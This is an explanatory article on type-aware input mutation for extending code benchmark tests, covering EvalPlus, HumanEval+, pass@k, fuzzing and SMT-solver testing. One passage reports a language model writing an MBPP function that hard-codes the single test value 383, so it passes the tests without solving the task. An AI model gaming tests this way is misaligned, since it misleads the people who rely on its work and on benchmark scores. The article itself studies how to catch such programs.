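# Type-aware mutation of seed inputs for extending code benchmark test suites

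## Why do wrong programs pass a code benchmark's tests?

A code benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks that researchers use to measure how well a language model writes programs. The model writes a program for each task, and the researchers run it on a few test inputs. The program counts as correct if every output is right, so a wrong program can pass if none of the inputs triggers its bug.

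Type-aware mutation makes more test inputs with little computation. It starts from seed inputs, a small set from the original benchmark or a language model, and changes their values by rules that depend on each value's data type, so that a number stays a number and a list stays a list. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) combined this method with seed inputs from ChatGPT to build EvalPlus, a system that adds tests to existing benchmarks. They used it to make HumanEval+, a version of the HumanEval benchmark with about 80 times as many tests. Researchers still use HumanEval+. For example, *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports all its results on it.

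### How HumanEval and MBPP judge a program

For OpenAI's HumanEval, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, 2021) wrote 164 Python tasks by hand, because a model's training data may already contain solutions to public exercises. Some of the tasks are about as hard as a simple software interview question.

The model receives a function signature (the function's name and arguments) and a docstring, a short English description that usually includes one or two worked examples. It does not receive the reference solution, which is the benchmark's own program for the task, or the test code, which calls the model's function on fixed inputs and compares each output with the expected one. In the toy example on OpenAI's page for the dataset, the signature is `return1()`, the reference solution returns 1, and the test checks that the output equals 1.

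*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced Google's MBPP, short for Mostly Basic Programming Problems. Crowdworkers with basic Python knowledge wrote its 974 tasks, each with a one-sentence description, a reference solution and three tests. The prompt included all three tests. Each test is a single line, such as `assert remove_Occ("hello","l") == "heo"`. The quality of the tasks varied. One description asked for "the number of squares in a rectangle" without further detail, and the researchers later checked and edited 426 of the tasks by hand.

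Both benchmarks run the model's program instead of comparing its text with the reference solution. Two correct programs can have very different text, and Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones on BLEU, a measure of textual overlap. The test software, OpenAI's *human-eval*, labels each program "passed", "timed out" or "failed", and one wrong output is enough to fail.

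### The pass@k score

A language model usually samples its answers at random, so the same prompt yields a different program each time. The usual score, pass@k, is the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. To estimate it for one task, researchers sample n programs, with n at least as large as k, count the number c that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

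where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k programs in which every program fails. The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

With n = 5 programs, of which c = 2 pass, and k = 2, there are C(5, 2) = 10 possible pairs. The three failing programs form C(3, 2) = 3 of these pairs, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Chen and colleagues show that the formula above is right on average, whereas using the pass rate of 2/5 to compute 1 − (3/5)² = 0.64 is biased and gives results that are too low on average. They used n = 200 and values of k up to 100.

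The formula cannot correct for bad tests, because c counts all the programs that passed, whether or not they are correct. A wrong program that passes every test is a false accept. If one of the two passing programs in the example is a false accept, the true value of c is 1, and pass@2 should be 1 − 6/10 = 0.4 instead of 0.7.

A wrong program that passes the tests inflates pass@k more when k is large. Suppose all 200 programs for a task are wrong, but one passes the tests. That program raises the task's pass@1 by only 0.005 but raises pass@100 by 0.5, because half of all possible groups of 100 programs include it.

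### What a pass can prove

The original test suites are small. MBPP has three tests per task. For HumanEval, Liu and colleagues count 9.6 per task on average, with a median of 7 and a minimum of 1. Even the average flatters the benchmark a little: four tasks have over 100 tests each, because their test code compares the program with the reference solution on random inputs, and without those four the average is 7.3. (Chen and colleagues themselves give 7.7.)

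More tests would help, but for most functions no finite number of tests can prove a program correct. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra pointed out in 1972 that testing can reveal bugs but can never establish that there are none. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes an exception for functions with a finite set of possible inputs. For example, a function of two true-or-false values has only four inputs, so a tester can try them all. A function of two lists has infinitely many, so for any finite test suite, a program could store the right answer to each test and return wrong answers for everything else.

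Language models occasionally write programs that pass the tests without solving the task. One MBPP task is to write a function that recognises Woodall numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 7, 23, 63, 159, 383. Only one of the three tests uses a number from the sequence, 383. Austin and colleagues report that their model wrote a function that returns True for 383 and False for everything else, which passes all three tests. They describe this as very rare.

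More often, a wrong program passes because the tests miss an honest mistake. Another MBPP task is to remove the first and last occurrence of a character from a string, and none of its three test strings contains the character more than twice. All the sampled programs deleted every occurrence, and every program from the researchers' best model passed. For "hellolloll", the right answer is "helollol", but deleting every "l" gives "heoo".

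To see how often wrong programs pass, Austin and colleagues picked 50 of their 500 evaluation tasks and wrote deliberately hard tests for them. The model had at least one passing program on 33 of the 50 tasks under the normal tests, and on 29 with the hard tests added. So about 12% of the tasks they had counted as solved were not. This figure is rough because the sample is small. A task also counts as solved if any of its 80 sampled programs passes, so the share of individual programs wrongly accepted could well be different.

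### A sorted list that loses its order

The example that Liu and colleagues use to introduce EvalPlus is HumanEval's task number 58. The function `common(l1, l2)` should return the elements that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's answer, with the variable names shortened, was this:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = list(set(l1).intersection(set(l2)))
    shared.sort()
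    return list(set(shared))
```

The first line finds the shared elements and the second sorts them. The last line converts the sorted list to a set and back, presumably to remove duplicates, although none remain. A Python set does not guarantee the order of its elements, so the sorting is lost.

Yet the program passes every HumanEval test for the task. On `[5,3,2,8], [3,2]` it returns the correct answer, `[2,3]`, because of how the standard Python interpreter stores a small set of integers. The interpreter puts each non-negative integer in a table with eight slots, using the remainder after division by 8 to choose the slot, and later reads the slots from first to last. The numbers 2 and 3 go in slots 2 and 3, so they come out in order. Any other small set of numbers from 0 to 7 also comes out in order.

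Liu and colleagues expose the bug with the input `[6,8,1], [6,8,1]`. The number 8 has remainder 0 and goes to the front, so the program returns `[8,1,6]` instead of the correct `[1,6,8]`.

This input is ordinary. Several of HumanEval's own tests for the task include an 8 in the first list, for instance `[4,3,2,8], [3,2,4]`, but none of them has an 8 in the second list, so the 8 never reaches the output. Adding an 8 to the second list of the existing test `[5,3,2,8], [3,2]` would have exposed the error, because the program would have returned `[8,2,3]`.

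More than one program makes this mistake. *The Counterfeit Conundrum* (2024), a study of incorrect programs written by language models, includes another wrong answer to the same task, which intersects the two sets and returns the result without sorting it at all. When Liu and colleagues ran 26 models on the extended tests (the original tests plus the added ones), almost all the scores fell.

### Right programs that fail

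Tests can also reject correct programs because of a fault in the test, in the rules about which inputs are allowed, or in the reference solution. Vague task descriptions make these false rejects more likely. If a docstring does not specify what should happen with an empty list or a negative number, two programmers can reasonably choose different behaviour, and a test on that input will fail one of their programs.

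In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026), the MBPP prompts omitted the function's name, but the tests called the function by name, so a program that used any other name failed even if its logic was correct. The researchers then added the name to each prompt and sampled 128 new programs per task from a Qwen model. Pass@128 rose from 12.45% to 79.38%. The two figures come from different sets of programs, so the difference is not an exact count of false rejects, but the missing name is clearly why the first score was so low.

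Some correct programs fail for reasons unrelated to the tests. OpenAI warns users of its test software that this can happen when the computer runs out of memory.

A program must pass every test in a suite, so adding tests can make a passing program fail but cannot make a failing one pass. Scores can therefore fall either because the new tests expose wrong programs or because the tests are faulty and reject correct ones. A large drop is weak evidence of a better suite until someone has checked that the programs that now fail are wrong.

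Grading errors matter more as models improve. When strong models solve nearly every task, their scores differ by only a few programs, so a few false accepts or false rejects can reverse a ranking. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) still tests models on HumanEval and MBPP, though it describes both as relatively easy by 2025 standards.

### Fuzzing

The missing 8 is easy to find by hand once the bug is known, but the search for inputs that expose unknown bugs across 164 tasks is better automated. Software testers have long done this with a family of methods called fuzzing, which run a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether anything goes wrong.

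*Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey, traces modern fuzzing to a 1990 experiment. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So fed random characters to the standard UNIX command-line programs and crashed 25–33% of them on each version they tested.

Most purely random inputs are invalid, so the program rejects them before its main logic runs. *Mutation-Based Fuzzing*, a chapter of the online textbook *The Fuzzing Book*, gives the example of a program that accepts web addresses. With 96 printable characters to choose from, the chance that seven random ones spell "http://" is 1 in 96⁷, or about 1 in 75 trillion. Mutation-based fuzzing instead starts from a valid address and changes it slightly by deleting a character, inserting one, or flipping a bit. Many of the results are still valid, and some make the program do something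 new. Making more changes to each input adds variety but also produces more invalid inputs.

A coverage-guided fuzzer records which parts of the program each input runs, keeps the inputs that reach a new part, and changes those to produce the next inputs. American Fuzzy Lop, first released in 2013, popularized this approach.

EvalPlus uses mutation without the coverage feedback. Miller and colleagues could recognise a failure by the crash, but EvalPlus also has to catch programs that run normally and return wrong answers. The faulty `common()`, for example, returns a plausible list in the wrong order. Only a comparison with the right answer reveals the bug, so EvalPlus needs a reference solution for every task.

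### Two meanings of "mutation"

In software testing, "mutation" can also mean changing the program instead of the input. A tester copies a correct program, adds one small bug, for example a minus sign in place of a plus, and runs the test suite on this copy, called a program mutant. If at least one test fails, the suite has "killed" the mutant, and the share of mutants that a suite kills is its mutation score. The purpose is to judge the tests. *Mutation Testing Advances*, a survey of the field by Papadakis, Kintis and colleagues, lists this as the typical use, alongside guiding the creation of new tests.

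The Fuzzing Book's *Mutation Analysis* explains why testers use this technique, with the example of a function that classifies triangles as equilateral, isosceles or scalene. One suite of five tests checks for the exact category. Another uses the same five triangles, but for four of them it checks only that the answer is not "equilateral". Both suites run the same lines, so their code coverage is equal. The textbook then adds a bug that makes the function return no answer for one kind of isosceles triangle, and only the first suite catches it.

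A mutated input is a new test, while a program mutant is used to measure how good tests are. A study can use both. In *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis*, Görz, Mathis and colleagues (2023) plant bugs in programs to compare fuzzers, many of which work by mutating inputs. In EvalPlus, Liu and colleagues use the word "mutant" for both. Mutated inputs make up most of the added tests, and program mutants help decide which tests to keep in a smaller, faster version of the suite.

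## Where do the seed inputs come from?

EvalPlus takes its seed inputs from the benchmark's own tests and from ChatGPT, whose job is to add harder ones.

### The seed prompt

For each task, Liu and colleagues give ChatGPT the reference solution, a few randomly chosen existing test inputs, and an instruction to write more. For the `common(l1, l2)` task, they show the example inputs `[4,3,2,8], []`, `[5,3,2,8], [3,2]`, and `[4,3,2,8], [3,2,4]`, and ask for "corner-case inputs" in the same format. In other versions of the instruction, they ask for "difficult" or "complex" inputs instead.

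Three prompts per task yield about 30 seeds. For the 164 tasks in HumanEval, that makes roughly 500 prompts and 5,000 seeds.

Some of these seeds may be inputs the function was never meant to handle, so correct programs could fail on them. EvalPlus therefore discards any seed that breaks the task's input contract, a checkable condition that valid inputs must meet.

ChatGPT writes only the inputs, and the reference solution computes the correct outputs. This matters because language models often make mistakes when they write whole tests. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four models wrote test suites from a specification alone, and a correct human-written program passed only 30–56% of the suites, depending on the model. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi and Luo, 2026) examined 14,320 tests from four models and found that 19.7% did not run successfully. Among the test failures,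 15.6% involved a wrong expected output. A seed input has no expected output, so at worst it is useless or invalid, and the contract should catch the invalid ones.

### Why not let the model write all the inputs?

Suppose a function accepts only palindromes, and one seed is "racecar". Deleting one letter leaves a palindrome only if that letter is the middle "e", so six of the seven possible deletions produce an invalid input. Rules based on data types cannot prevent this, because "acecar" is also a string. ChatGPT can read the reference solution, work out that the input must be a palindrome, and write new ones. Liu and colleagues say that such constraints are extremely difficult for traditional generators to satisfy unless someone encodes them by hand.

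But the EvalPlus paper also describes ChatGPT as too slow and expensive to write inputs in bulk. It gives no prices, though its other figures suggest the scale. EvalPlus uses mutation, which needs no extra prompts, to make about 1,000 more inputs per task within a one-hour limit. At ten inputs per prompt, ChatGPT would need 100 extra prompts per task to match that, or 16,400 for the whole benchmark.

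ChatGPT writes a few seed inputs that respect the task's hidden rules, and mutation generates many more from them without using the code. Many of the mutated inputs will still break a rule like the one for palindromes, but they start from a valid input.

### Mutation first, then the model

*CODAMOSA* (Lemieux, Inala and colleagues, 2023) had already combined model-written tests with mutation, but in the opposite order. Its tool generates tests for Python modules to maximize coverage, the share of a module's lines and branches that the tests run. It starts with random tests, mutates them, and keeps those that reach new code. When coverage has not improved for about 25 rounds, it prompts Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, to write tests for functions that the current tests barely reach. It then mutates those tests too.

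Their main example is a function called `bump_version`, which raises a version number, such as from "1.2.2" to "1.2.3". A random string makes the function fail immediately with an error, and mutation is very unlikely to turn one into a valid version number. Codex writes a test with a valid version number, but uses only ordinary values for the argument that selects which part to raise. Mutation then supplies negative and out-of-range values for that argument. Over 16 runs, mutation alone covered an average of 18.4% of the module, Codex alone 64.5%, and the combination 91.8%.

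Lemieux and colleagues chose this example because the combination does so well on it. Across all 486 modules they tested, with ten minutes per run, the results were less dramatic but still favourable:

| Compared with | Modules where the combination had significantly higher coverage | Modules where it had significantly lower coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation alone | 173 | 10 |
| Codex alone | 279 | 4 |

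Running the two methods separately and pooling their tests could give part of this benefit. Lemieux and colleagues compared the pooled tests with the combined method on the 429 modules where they could rerun the tests. The combined method did significantly better on 72 modules and significantly worse on 43, with no significant difference on the other 314. The pooled tests had twice the search time, so the comparison somewhat understates the benefit of combining the methods.

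Lemieux and colleagues also looked at the 20 modules where the combination gained most over mutation alone. On 15 of them, the gain depended on strings with particular contents or formats, such as version numbers. This supports Liu and colleagues' reason for using a language model, but only indirectly, because the experiment measured coverage, not how many wrong programs the tests caught.

In an average run, their tool sent 60 queries to Codex and spent 413 of the 600 seconds waiting for replies. It did worse than mutation alone on ten modules, which Lemieux and colleagues attribute mainly to wasted search time. EvalPlus avoids these interruptions by collecting its seeds before mutation starts, but it then cannot ask the model for help with whatever mutation fails to reach.

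Another way to use fewer queries is to have the model write a program that generates seeds. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Seed Generation in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024) introduced SeedMind, a system that does this and has the model revise its generator based on coverage feedback. In tests on real-world software, the resulting seeds were about as useful as human-made ones. A generator can encode a rule such as "write half the string, then mirror it", so it could in principle produce thousands of palindromes from a few queries.

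### Showing the model the task instead of the code

*VeriScale* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends Verina, a benchmark in which models write programs and formal specifications in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. It keeps the two steps of EvalPlus but uses a different seed prompt. The prompt contains the task description, the names and types of the function's parameters, a few example inputs, and the precondition (Verina's formal version of an input contract), but not the reference solution. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex then writes 40 candidate inputs per task in a single round.

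The prompt calls for both valid and invalid inputs. For example, one Verina task converts a list of binary digits into a number, and its precondition requires every digit to be 0 or 1, so the input `[1,2,1]` is invalid. EvalPlus would discard this input, but Bai and colleagues keep it to check whether a model's specification rejects it.

A prompt that includes the reference solution's code shows the model which special cases the solution handles, so the model can write an input for each. But if the solution overlooks a case, a model that reads it may overlook the case too. Konstantinou (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, found that tests models wrote after faulty code caught significantly fewer faults than tests written independently. Those tests included expected outputs, so the models could also copy a fault into them. EvalPlus never asks ChatGPT to write expected outputs,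 so the effect on inputs alone may well be smaller. Bai and colleagues did not compare their prompt with one that includes the code, so it is unclear which gives better seeds.

A better prompt may not fix every gap. Shi and Luo tried four prompting strategies and found that the models mostly tested normal inputs and left unusual values unchecked, even for simple functions. The models covered boundary cases that they could infer directly but did poorly on the rest. This is presumably why both seed prompts include an explicit request for edge cases, though a model may still miss the ones that matter.

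Bai and colleagues report $58.89 in API costs for their whole expansion stage. That total covers the seeds, the specifications that several other models wrote, and the deliberately wrong programs that GPT-5.3-Codex wrote to exploit them, so the seeds alone cost less. At the same rate, ten times as many seeds, or 400 per task, would have cost under $600. For a benchmark of this size, cost now seems a weak reason to prefer mutation. However, Bai and colleagues did not test whether a model could write 400 inputs for one task without repeating itself.

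### Do seeds favour the model that wrote them?

If a model tends to miss certain cases, seeds that it wrote could make its own programs look more correct than they are. A model that doesn't handle empty lists in its programs may also leave them out of its test inputs, so its seeds would miss the bug. Another model might make different mistakes, which the same seeds would catch. Mutation may not remove the first model's advantage, because small changes to the seeds leave many of the new inputs close to the originals.

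Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025) raise this concern about EvalPlus in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*. To estimate how often a model's programs are wrong without using a reference solution, they sample several programs from the model and run them on the same inputs. If two programs disagree on an input, at least one must be wrong. They compared 16 models this way on HumanEval and MBPP, and needed inputs that would be fair to all of them.

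They suspected the bias but did not measure it. Their experiments vary the number of programs, the number of test inputs and the randomness of the model's sampling, but not the source of the seeds. Researchers could measure the bias by having several models write both seeds and programs, then checking whether each model's programs pass more often on its own seeds than on other models' seeds, after adjusting for how hard each seed is for all the models.

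ChatGPT wrote the seeds for HumanEval+ and was also one of the models that Liu and colleagues ranked. With one program per task, it tied for second place among their models on the original tests and came fourth on the extended ones. This is weak evidence that its own seeds didn't give it a large advantage, since ChatGPT might have scored even lower on seeds from another model.

The closest thing to a measurement comes from *AutoCodeBench* (2025), a benchmark that models built almost entirely. DeepSeek-V3 generated code and DeepSeek-R1 criticized the results. Researchers then used 3,600 items in six programming languages to track how several models' scores changed at each stage of construction. The criticism stage helped DeepSeek-R1, but it helped OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro more than it helped DeepSeek-V3. The researchers concluded that there was probably some bias towards DeepSeek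 models but that its impact was minimal. This is weak evidence about seeds, because the DeepSeek models shaped whole problems and tests as well as inputs, and there was no version built by another company's models for comparison.

Valentin and colleagues used only the benchmarks' own inputs as seeds for type-aware mutation, so none of the 16 models they compared could gain an advantage by having written the seeds. The drawback is that mutation starts from far fewer inputs than in EvalPlus, where ChatGPT adds about 30 per task. If none of those few inputs is close to one that exposes a bug, more mutations are needed to reach one.

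For tasks with no existing inputs, Valentin and colleagues suggest either accepting model-written seeds or finding seeds by coverage-guided fuzzing. Fuzzing would avoid the bias, but they warn that it makes testing less efficient. It would also work poorly for functions like `bump_version`, where random changes almost never produce an input in the right format.

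## How does the mutator change a value according to its type?

Type-aware mutation comes from testing SMT solvers, which are programs that determine whether a logical formula about numbers, strings or other data can be true. Given the formula "x is an integer, x > 3 and x < 5", a solver should return yes, because x = 4 works. Tools that verify software rely on these results, so a wrong one can make a faulty program seem proven correct.

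### Operators in logical formulas

*On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (Winterer, Zhang and Su, 2020) tested two leading solvers, Z3 and CVC4, by swapping one operator for another in existing formulas. One seed contains the condition (2·a)/a > a·a > 1, where a is a real number. Replacing ">" with "·" turns the condition into a product, which is a number where the formula needs a true or false value, so the solver rejects the formula before its main logic runs. Replacing ">" with "=" gives (2·a)/a = a·a = 1, which is still a condition, so the solver has to work on it.

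Winterer and colleagues therefore swapped an operator only for another that takes the same argument types and returns the same result type. The resulting formula is always well-typed and can go through another swap. In the example, changing a·a to a/a gives (2·a)/a = a/a = 1. The standard for these formulas lets a division by zero take any value, so a = 0 is a solution, but Z3 incorrectly reported that there was none.

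To spot wrong answers like this one, they ran both solvers on each new formula and looked for disagreements. In a year they reported 1,092 bugs, of which the solvers' developers confirmed 819 and fixed 685. Their tool, OpFuzz, has only 212 lines of code.

OpFuzz can run out of mutations, because a formula has a fixed number of operators and each often has only two or three possible replacements. *Generative Type-Aware Mutation for Testing SMT Solvers* (Park, Winterer and colleagues, 2021) removed that limit by building new expressions. Its tool, TypeFuzz, replaces an expression in the formula with an operator that returns the same type, using pieces of the same formula as the operator's arguments. For example, it replaced a string variable `x` with "the number 0 written as a string", using a 0 from elsewhere in the formula. Z3 again gave a wrong answer on the resulting formula. TypeFuzz led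 to 237 bug reports in about eight months, 189 of them confirmed, even though earlier testing had prompted hundreds of fixes.

Even in these formulas, a replacement of the matching type can be invalid. A formula can define a variable that exists only inside one part. If TypeFuzz copied an expression with that variable to another part, the variable would be undefined there, so Park and colleagues added a separate check for this.

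Liu and colleagues cite OpFuzz as the source of type-aware mutation. OpFuzz changes the operators in a formula and leaves its numbers alone, whereas EvalPlus changes the numbers, strings and lists that a tester passes to a Python function. Both methods require a replacement to have the same type as the original. The hundreds of solver bugs that OpFuzz found are therefore encouraging, but they are not direct evidence that adding 1 to a number will expose a wrong program in HumanEval.

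### The mutation loop

For each task, EvalPlus keeps a pool of inputs, which at the start contains only the seeds. The loop works like this:

```
pool = seed inputs
added = empty list

while added has fewer than 1,000 inputs and an hour has not passed:
    x = a random input from pool
    y = Mutate(x)
    if y satisfies the task's input contract:
        put y in pool
        put y in added
```

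Every accepted input joins the pool, where later rounds can change it again, so small changes accumulate. The contract check comes before an input joins, so an input that breaks the contract never becomes the starting point for others.

The limits of one hour and 1,000 inputs per task are generous for such simple operations, since they allow 3.6 seconds for each accepted input. All 164 tasks need at most 164 hours of computing, which several machines can share. The loop does not run any of the models' programs, so Liu and colleagues had to generate the inputs only once. EvalPlus's public release stores the added inputs in a separate field, `plus_input`, next to the original benchmark's `base_input`, and the software reports scores with and without them.

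The loop does not always produce 1,000 new inputs. HumanEval+ has a median of 982.5 tests per task but an average of 764.1, and one task has 12. Functions with only a few possible inputs cannot reach 1,000. A strict contract could also cause a shortfall if nearly every change violates it.

### The rules for each type

`Mutate` starts by checking the type of the value itself. This suits Python, where a function's signature need not declare the types of its arguments. It then applies one of the rules for that type:

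| Type | Change | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| int, float | Add or subtract 1 | 7 → 8; 2.5 → 1.5 |
| bool | Pick True or False at random | True → False |
| None | Keep None | None → None |
| str | Remove a substring, repeat one, or replace one with a mutated version of itself | "hello" → "heo"; "hello" → "hellolo" |
| list | Remove a random item, repeat one, insert a mutated copy of one, or replace one with a mutated version | [3, 8] → [3]; [3, 8] → [3, 8, 9]; [3, 8] → [3, 7] |
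| tuple | Convert to a list, apply a list rule, convert back | (3, 8) → (4, 8) |
| set | Convert to a list, apply a list rule, convert back | {3, 8} → {3, 7} |
| dict | Remove a key and its value, mutate the value of a key, or add a pair made by mutating an existing key and value | {"a": 1} → {"a": 2}; {"a": 1} → {"a": 1, "aa": 2} |

The rules for lists, dictionaries and strings call `Mutate` recursively on a part of the value, so a few rules can handle data nested to any depth. For example, to replace an item in a list of lists, `Mutate` picks an inner list and applies a list rule to it, which may then change a number inside that list.

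Some of these changes have no effect. A random choice between True and False returns the old value half the time. Repeating an item in a set does nothing, because the duplicate disappears when the list becomes a set again. A new dictionary key may match an existing one, in which case the new pair replaces the old one.

The rules also cannot produce many ordinary values. A float changes in steps of 1, so 2.5 can become 1.5 or 3.5 but never 2.49, and the tests would miss a rounding error that appears only at 2.49. The string rules delete and repeat existing characters. If every seed string is in lower case, they cannot produce a capital letter, so the tests would not catch a vowel counter that ignores "A". The list rules remove, repeat or copy items, so they cannot change an empty list.

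The mutator leaves None unchanged and never turns a number into None. If a function accepts a number or None, or a number or a string, the seeds must include both types. Keeping the type fixed avoids many senseless inputs, but it leaves the choice of types to whoever wrote the seeds.

### Ingredient reuse

EvalPlus can also change a value using a method adapted from earlier fuzzers. It collects "ingredients", which are pieces of data that have appeared in a task's inputs, and sometimes uses one to fill in a mutated input.

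Liu and colleagues added the reuse of values from seed inputs to reduce the number of mutated inputs that break subtle constraints. Suppose a function takes the name of a weekday. The string rules might turn "Monday" into "Moday" or "MonMonday", neither of which is valid. But if another seed contains "Friday", the mutator can replace "Monday" with "Friday". It needs no rule about weekdays to do this, because "Friday" has already appeared in a valid input.

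Ingredient reuse also lets the mutator make larger changes. To expose the faulty `common()` function, the mutator could add an 8 to the second list of `[5,3,2,8], [3,2]`. The insertion rule adds a mutated copy of an existing item, so it can add only 1, 2, 3 or 4 to `[3,2]`. Producing an 8 this way takes at least five changes, because the mutator must insert a 4 and then raise it to 5, 6, 7 and 8. With reuse, it can copy the 8 from the first list in one change.

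However, reuse cannot supply a value that no input contains. Park and colleagues describe the same weakness in TypeFuzz, which could miss a bug that depends on the number 5 if 5 does not appear in the seed formula. EvalPlus is slightly less limited because it can also add or subtract 1, but this only produces numbers near the existing ones. ChatGPT's seeds therefore give the mutator starting points and also supply values for it to reuse.

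### Three changes by hand

Suppose a function receives a dictionary of students' marks and returns each student's average. One seed has two students, and the mutator changes it three times:

```
seed:      {"ann": [70, 85], "bob": [92]}
change 1:  {"ann": [70, 86], "bob": [92]}
change 2:  {"ann": [70, 86], "bob": [92], "bobob": [92, 92]}
change 3:  {"ann": [70, 86], "bob": [100], "bobob": [92, 92]}
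```

For the first change, `Mutate` receives a dictionary and selects the rule that changes the value of a key. It selects the key "ann", whose value is a list, and calls itself on that list. It then selects the rule that replaces an item, picks 85, and calls itself on 85. Because 85 is an integer, it adds 1. The new list goes back into the dictionary, and everything else stays the same.

The second change adds a pair based on "bob". The string rule repeats "ob" to make the key "bobob", and the list rule repeats the only mark. This gives the function a third student and a list with two equal marks, neither of which was in the seed.

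The third change uses an ingredient. If another seed for this task contains a mark of 100, the mutator can replace Bob's 92 with it. Reaching 100 by adding 1 at a time would have taken eight changes. A program that mishandles full marks would fail on the new input.

Each of the three results is a separate test. In the real loop, they would rarely occur in a row, because the mutator picks a random input from the whole pool each time. A fourth change might delete Bob's only mark and leave an empty list. The types would still be right, but whether the function must accept a student without marks depends on the task.

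### A formal version

Bai and colleagues give type-aware mutation a mathematical definition in VeriScale, the system that extended the Verina benchmark. They describe a mutator as five parts, M = (T, D, O, p, q):

- T is the set of input types, such as integers, natural numbers, strings and lists of integers.
- D gives each type τ its domain D_τ, the set of all values of that type. For natural numbers this is 0, 1, 2 and so on.
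- O gives each type a finite set of mutation schemas. A schema is a rule with a blank in it, such as "add δ to x".
- p gives the probability of choosing each schema for a type.
- q gives the probability of each way to fill in the blank, which may depend on the value x.

The mutator changes a value x of type τ by drawing a schema s from the distribution p and a parameter θ from the distribution q. It then applies s to x with parameter θ and returns the result, s(x; θ).

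Mutation preserves a value's type because the definition requires every schema to return a value in D_τ when given a value in D_τ, whichever parameters the mutator draws. Each step starts from the previous step's result, so a chain of any length also preserves the type.

The proof is short because the hard part is writing schemas that meet this condition. Subtracting 2 from the natural number 1 gives −1, which is not a natural number, so Bai and colleagues replace any negative result with 0. They do the same for each new item in a list of natural numbers.

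For integers, they use two schemas, x + δ and δ·x, with δ equal to −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. The mutator chooses between the schemas with equal probability and then picks δ with equal probability, so each of the ten combinations has a chance of 0.1. Starting from 5 or from 0, the results are:

| δ | 5 + δ | δ·5 | 0 + δ | δ·0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3 | −10 | −2 | 0 |
| −1 | 4 | −5 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
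| 1 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

For 5, as for every integer except 0, two of the ten results equal the original value, so a step leaves it unchanged with probability 0.2. For 0, all five multiplications and one addition give 0, so the probability is 0.6. Zero is worth testing because it is a common special case, but testing it more than once adds nothing.

Multiplication wastes some steps, but it can change a value by more. Five steps of EvalPlus's rule can raise 5 to at most 10, while five steps of VeriScale's rule can raise it to 160 by doubling it each time. Such large increases are rare, because each doubling has a probability of at most 0.1.

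VeriScale mutates a list by changing an item, appending a number from −5 to 5, deleting an item, or reversing the list, each with probability 1/4. Appending can extend an empty list, which EvalPlus's published rules cannot do. Reversal can turn an ascending list into a descending one, a useful test for a sorting function, in one step. EvalPlus has no reversal rule and would usually need many changes to do the same.

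VeriScale mutates strings more crudely, by emptying them, reversing them, or appending a special character. It has no string rule for deleting or changing an individual character, though it does both for lists of characters. An empty string stays empty with probability 2/3, because emptying or reversing it has no effect.

VeriScale reuses an ingredient with probability 0.3, and the probabilities above apply only when it doesn't. Each mutation has up to five consecutive steps, each of which changes one of the function's parameters. If the 0.3 applies separately at every step, a five-step mutation includes at least one reused value with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. Bai and colleagues allow up to 15 mutations per seed, so 40 seeds can yield at most 600 mutated inputs.

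### How far do the inputs move from the seeds?

Liu and colleagues do not report how many changes separate their mutated inputs from the seeds, but we can estimate the number roughly from their settings. We assume 30 seeds, 1,000 accepted inputs, one change per round, and an equal chance of picking any input in the pool. For now, we ignore the contract, duplicates and ingredient reuse.

Let A be the average number of changes between a seed and a member of the pool, when the pool has n members. The next input is one change further than a randomly chosen member, so on average it is A + 1 changes from a seed. Adding it raises the pool's average by 1/(n + 1). The average starts at 0 with 30 seeds, so after 1,000 additions it is

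1/31 + 1/32 + … + 1/1030 ≈ 3.5.

The average stays low because the seeds and their early descendants remain in the pool, and the mutator keeps selecting them. Only about three of the 1,030 inputs would be ten or more changes from a seed. TypeFuzz instead applies 10 to 100 changes, each to the result of the last, so a full chain ends much further from its seed.

Running the loop for longer would not help much. With 10,000 accepted inputs instead of 1,000, the average rises only from 3.5 to 5.8.

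The details of the loop have a larger effect on the average number of changes. In slides for the NeurIPS 2023 conference, Liu and colleagues show a simpler version that mutates every input in the pool in each round, instead of picking one at random. The pool doubles each round and reaches 1,030 inputs in just over five rounds, with an average of about 2.6 changes each. Their paper, however, does not fix the number of changes per round at one. If the mutator made between one and five, as VeriScale does, with each number equally likely, the average would be about 11.

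A few changes of 1 move a number very little. Some add and others subtract, so after 3.5 changes an integer has typically moved by less than 2. For example, a faulty prime test that tries only 2, 3, 5 and 7 as divisors first gives a wrong answer at 121, which is 11 × 11. The mutator could expose this bug in one change from a seed of 120, but if the largest seed is 100, it needs 21 changes, all upwards.

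Duplicates complicate this example. HumanEval+ contains only distinct tests, and if the loop rejects duplicates as it runs, the pool has to spread out. Suppose a function takes one integer and the seeds are 30 consecutive integers. The only new values then lie just beyond the two ends. Collecting 1,000 of them would extend the range by about 500 in each direction, which is far enough to reach 121 but not to expose a bug that appears only above a million. This would take about 530,000 attempts, or 147 per second for an hour, which a computer can easily manage.

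Lists have so many possible variations that rejecting duplicates does little to move the search away from the seeds. Each change adds or removes at most one item, so seeds with five items mostly lead to lists with three to seven. A program that is correct but far too slow on a list of 10,000 items would pass unless one of the seeds was already long. Strings can grow faster, because a mutation can repeat the whole string and double its length.

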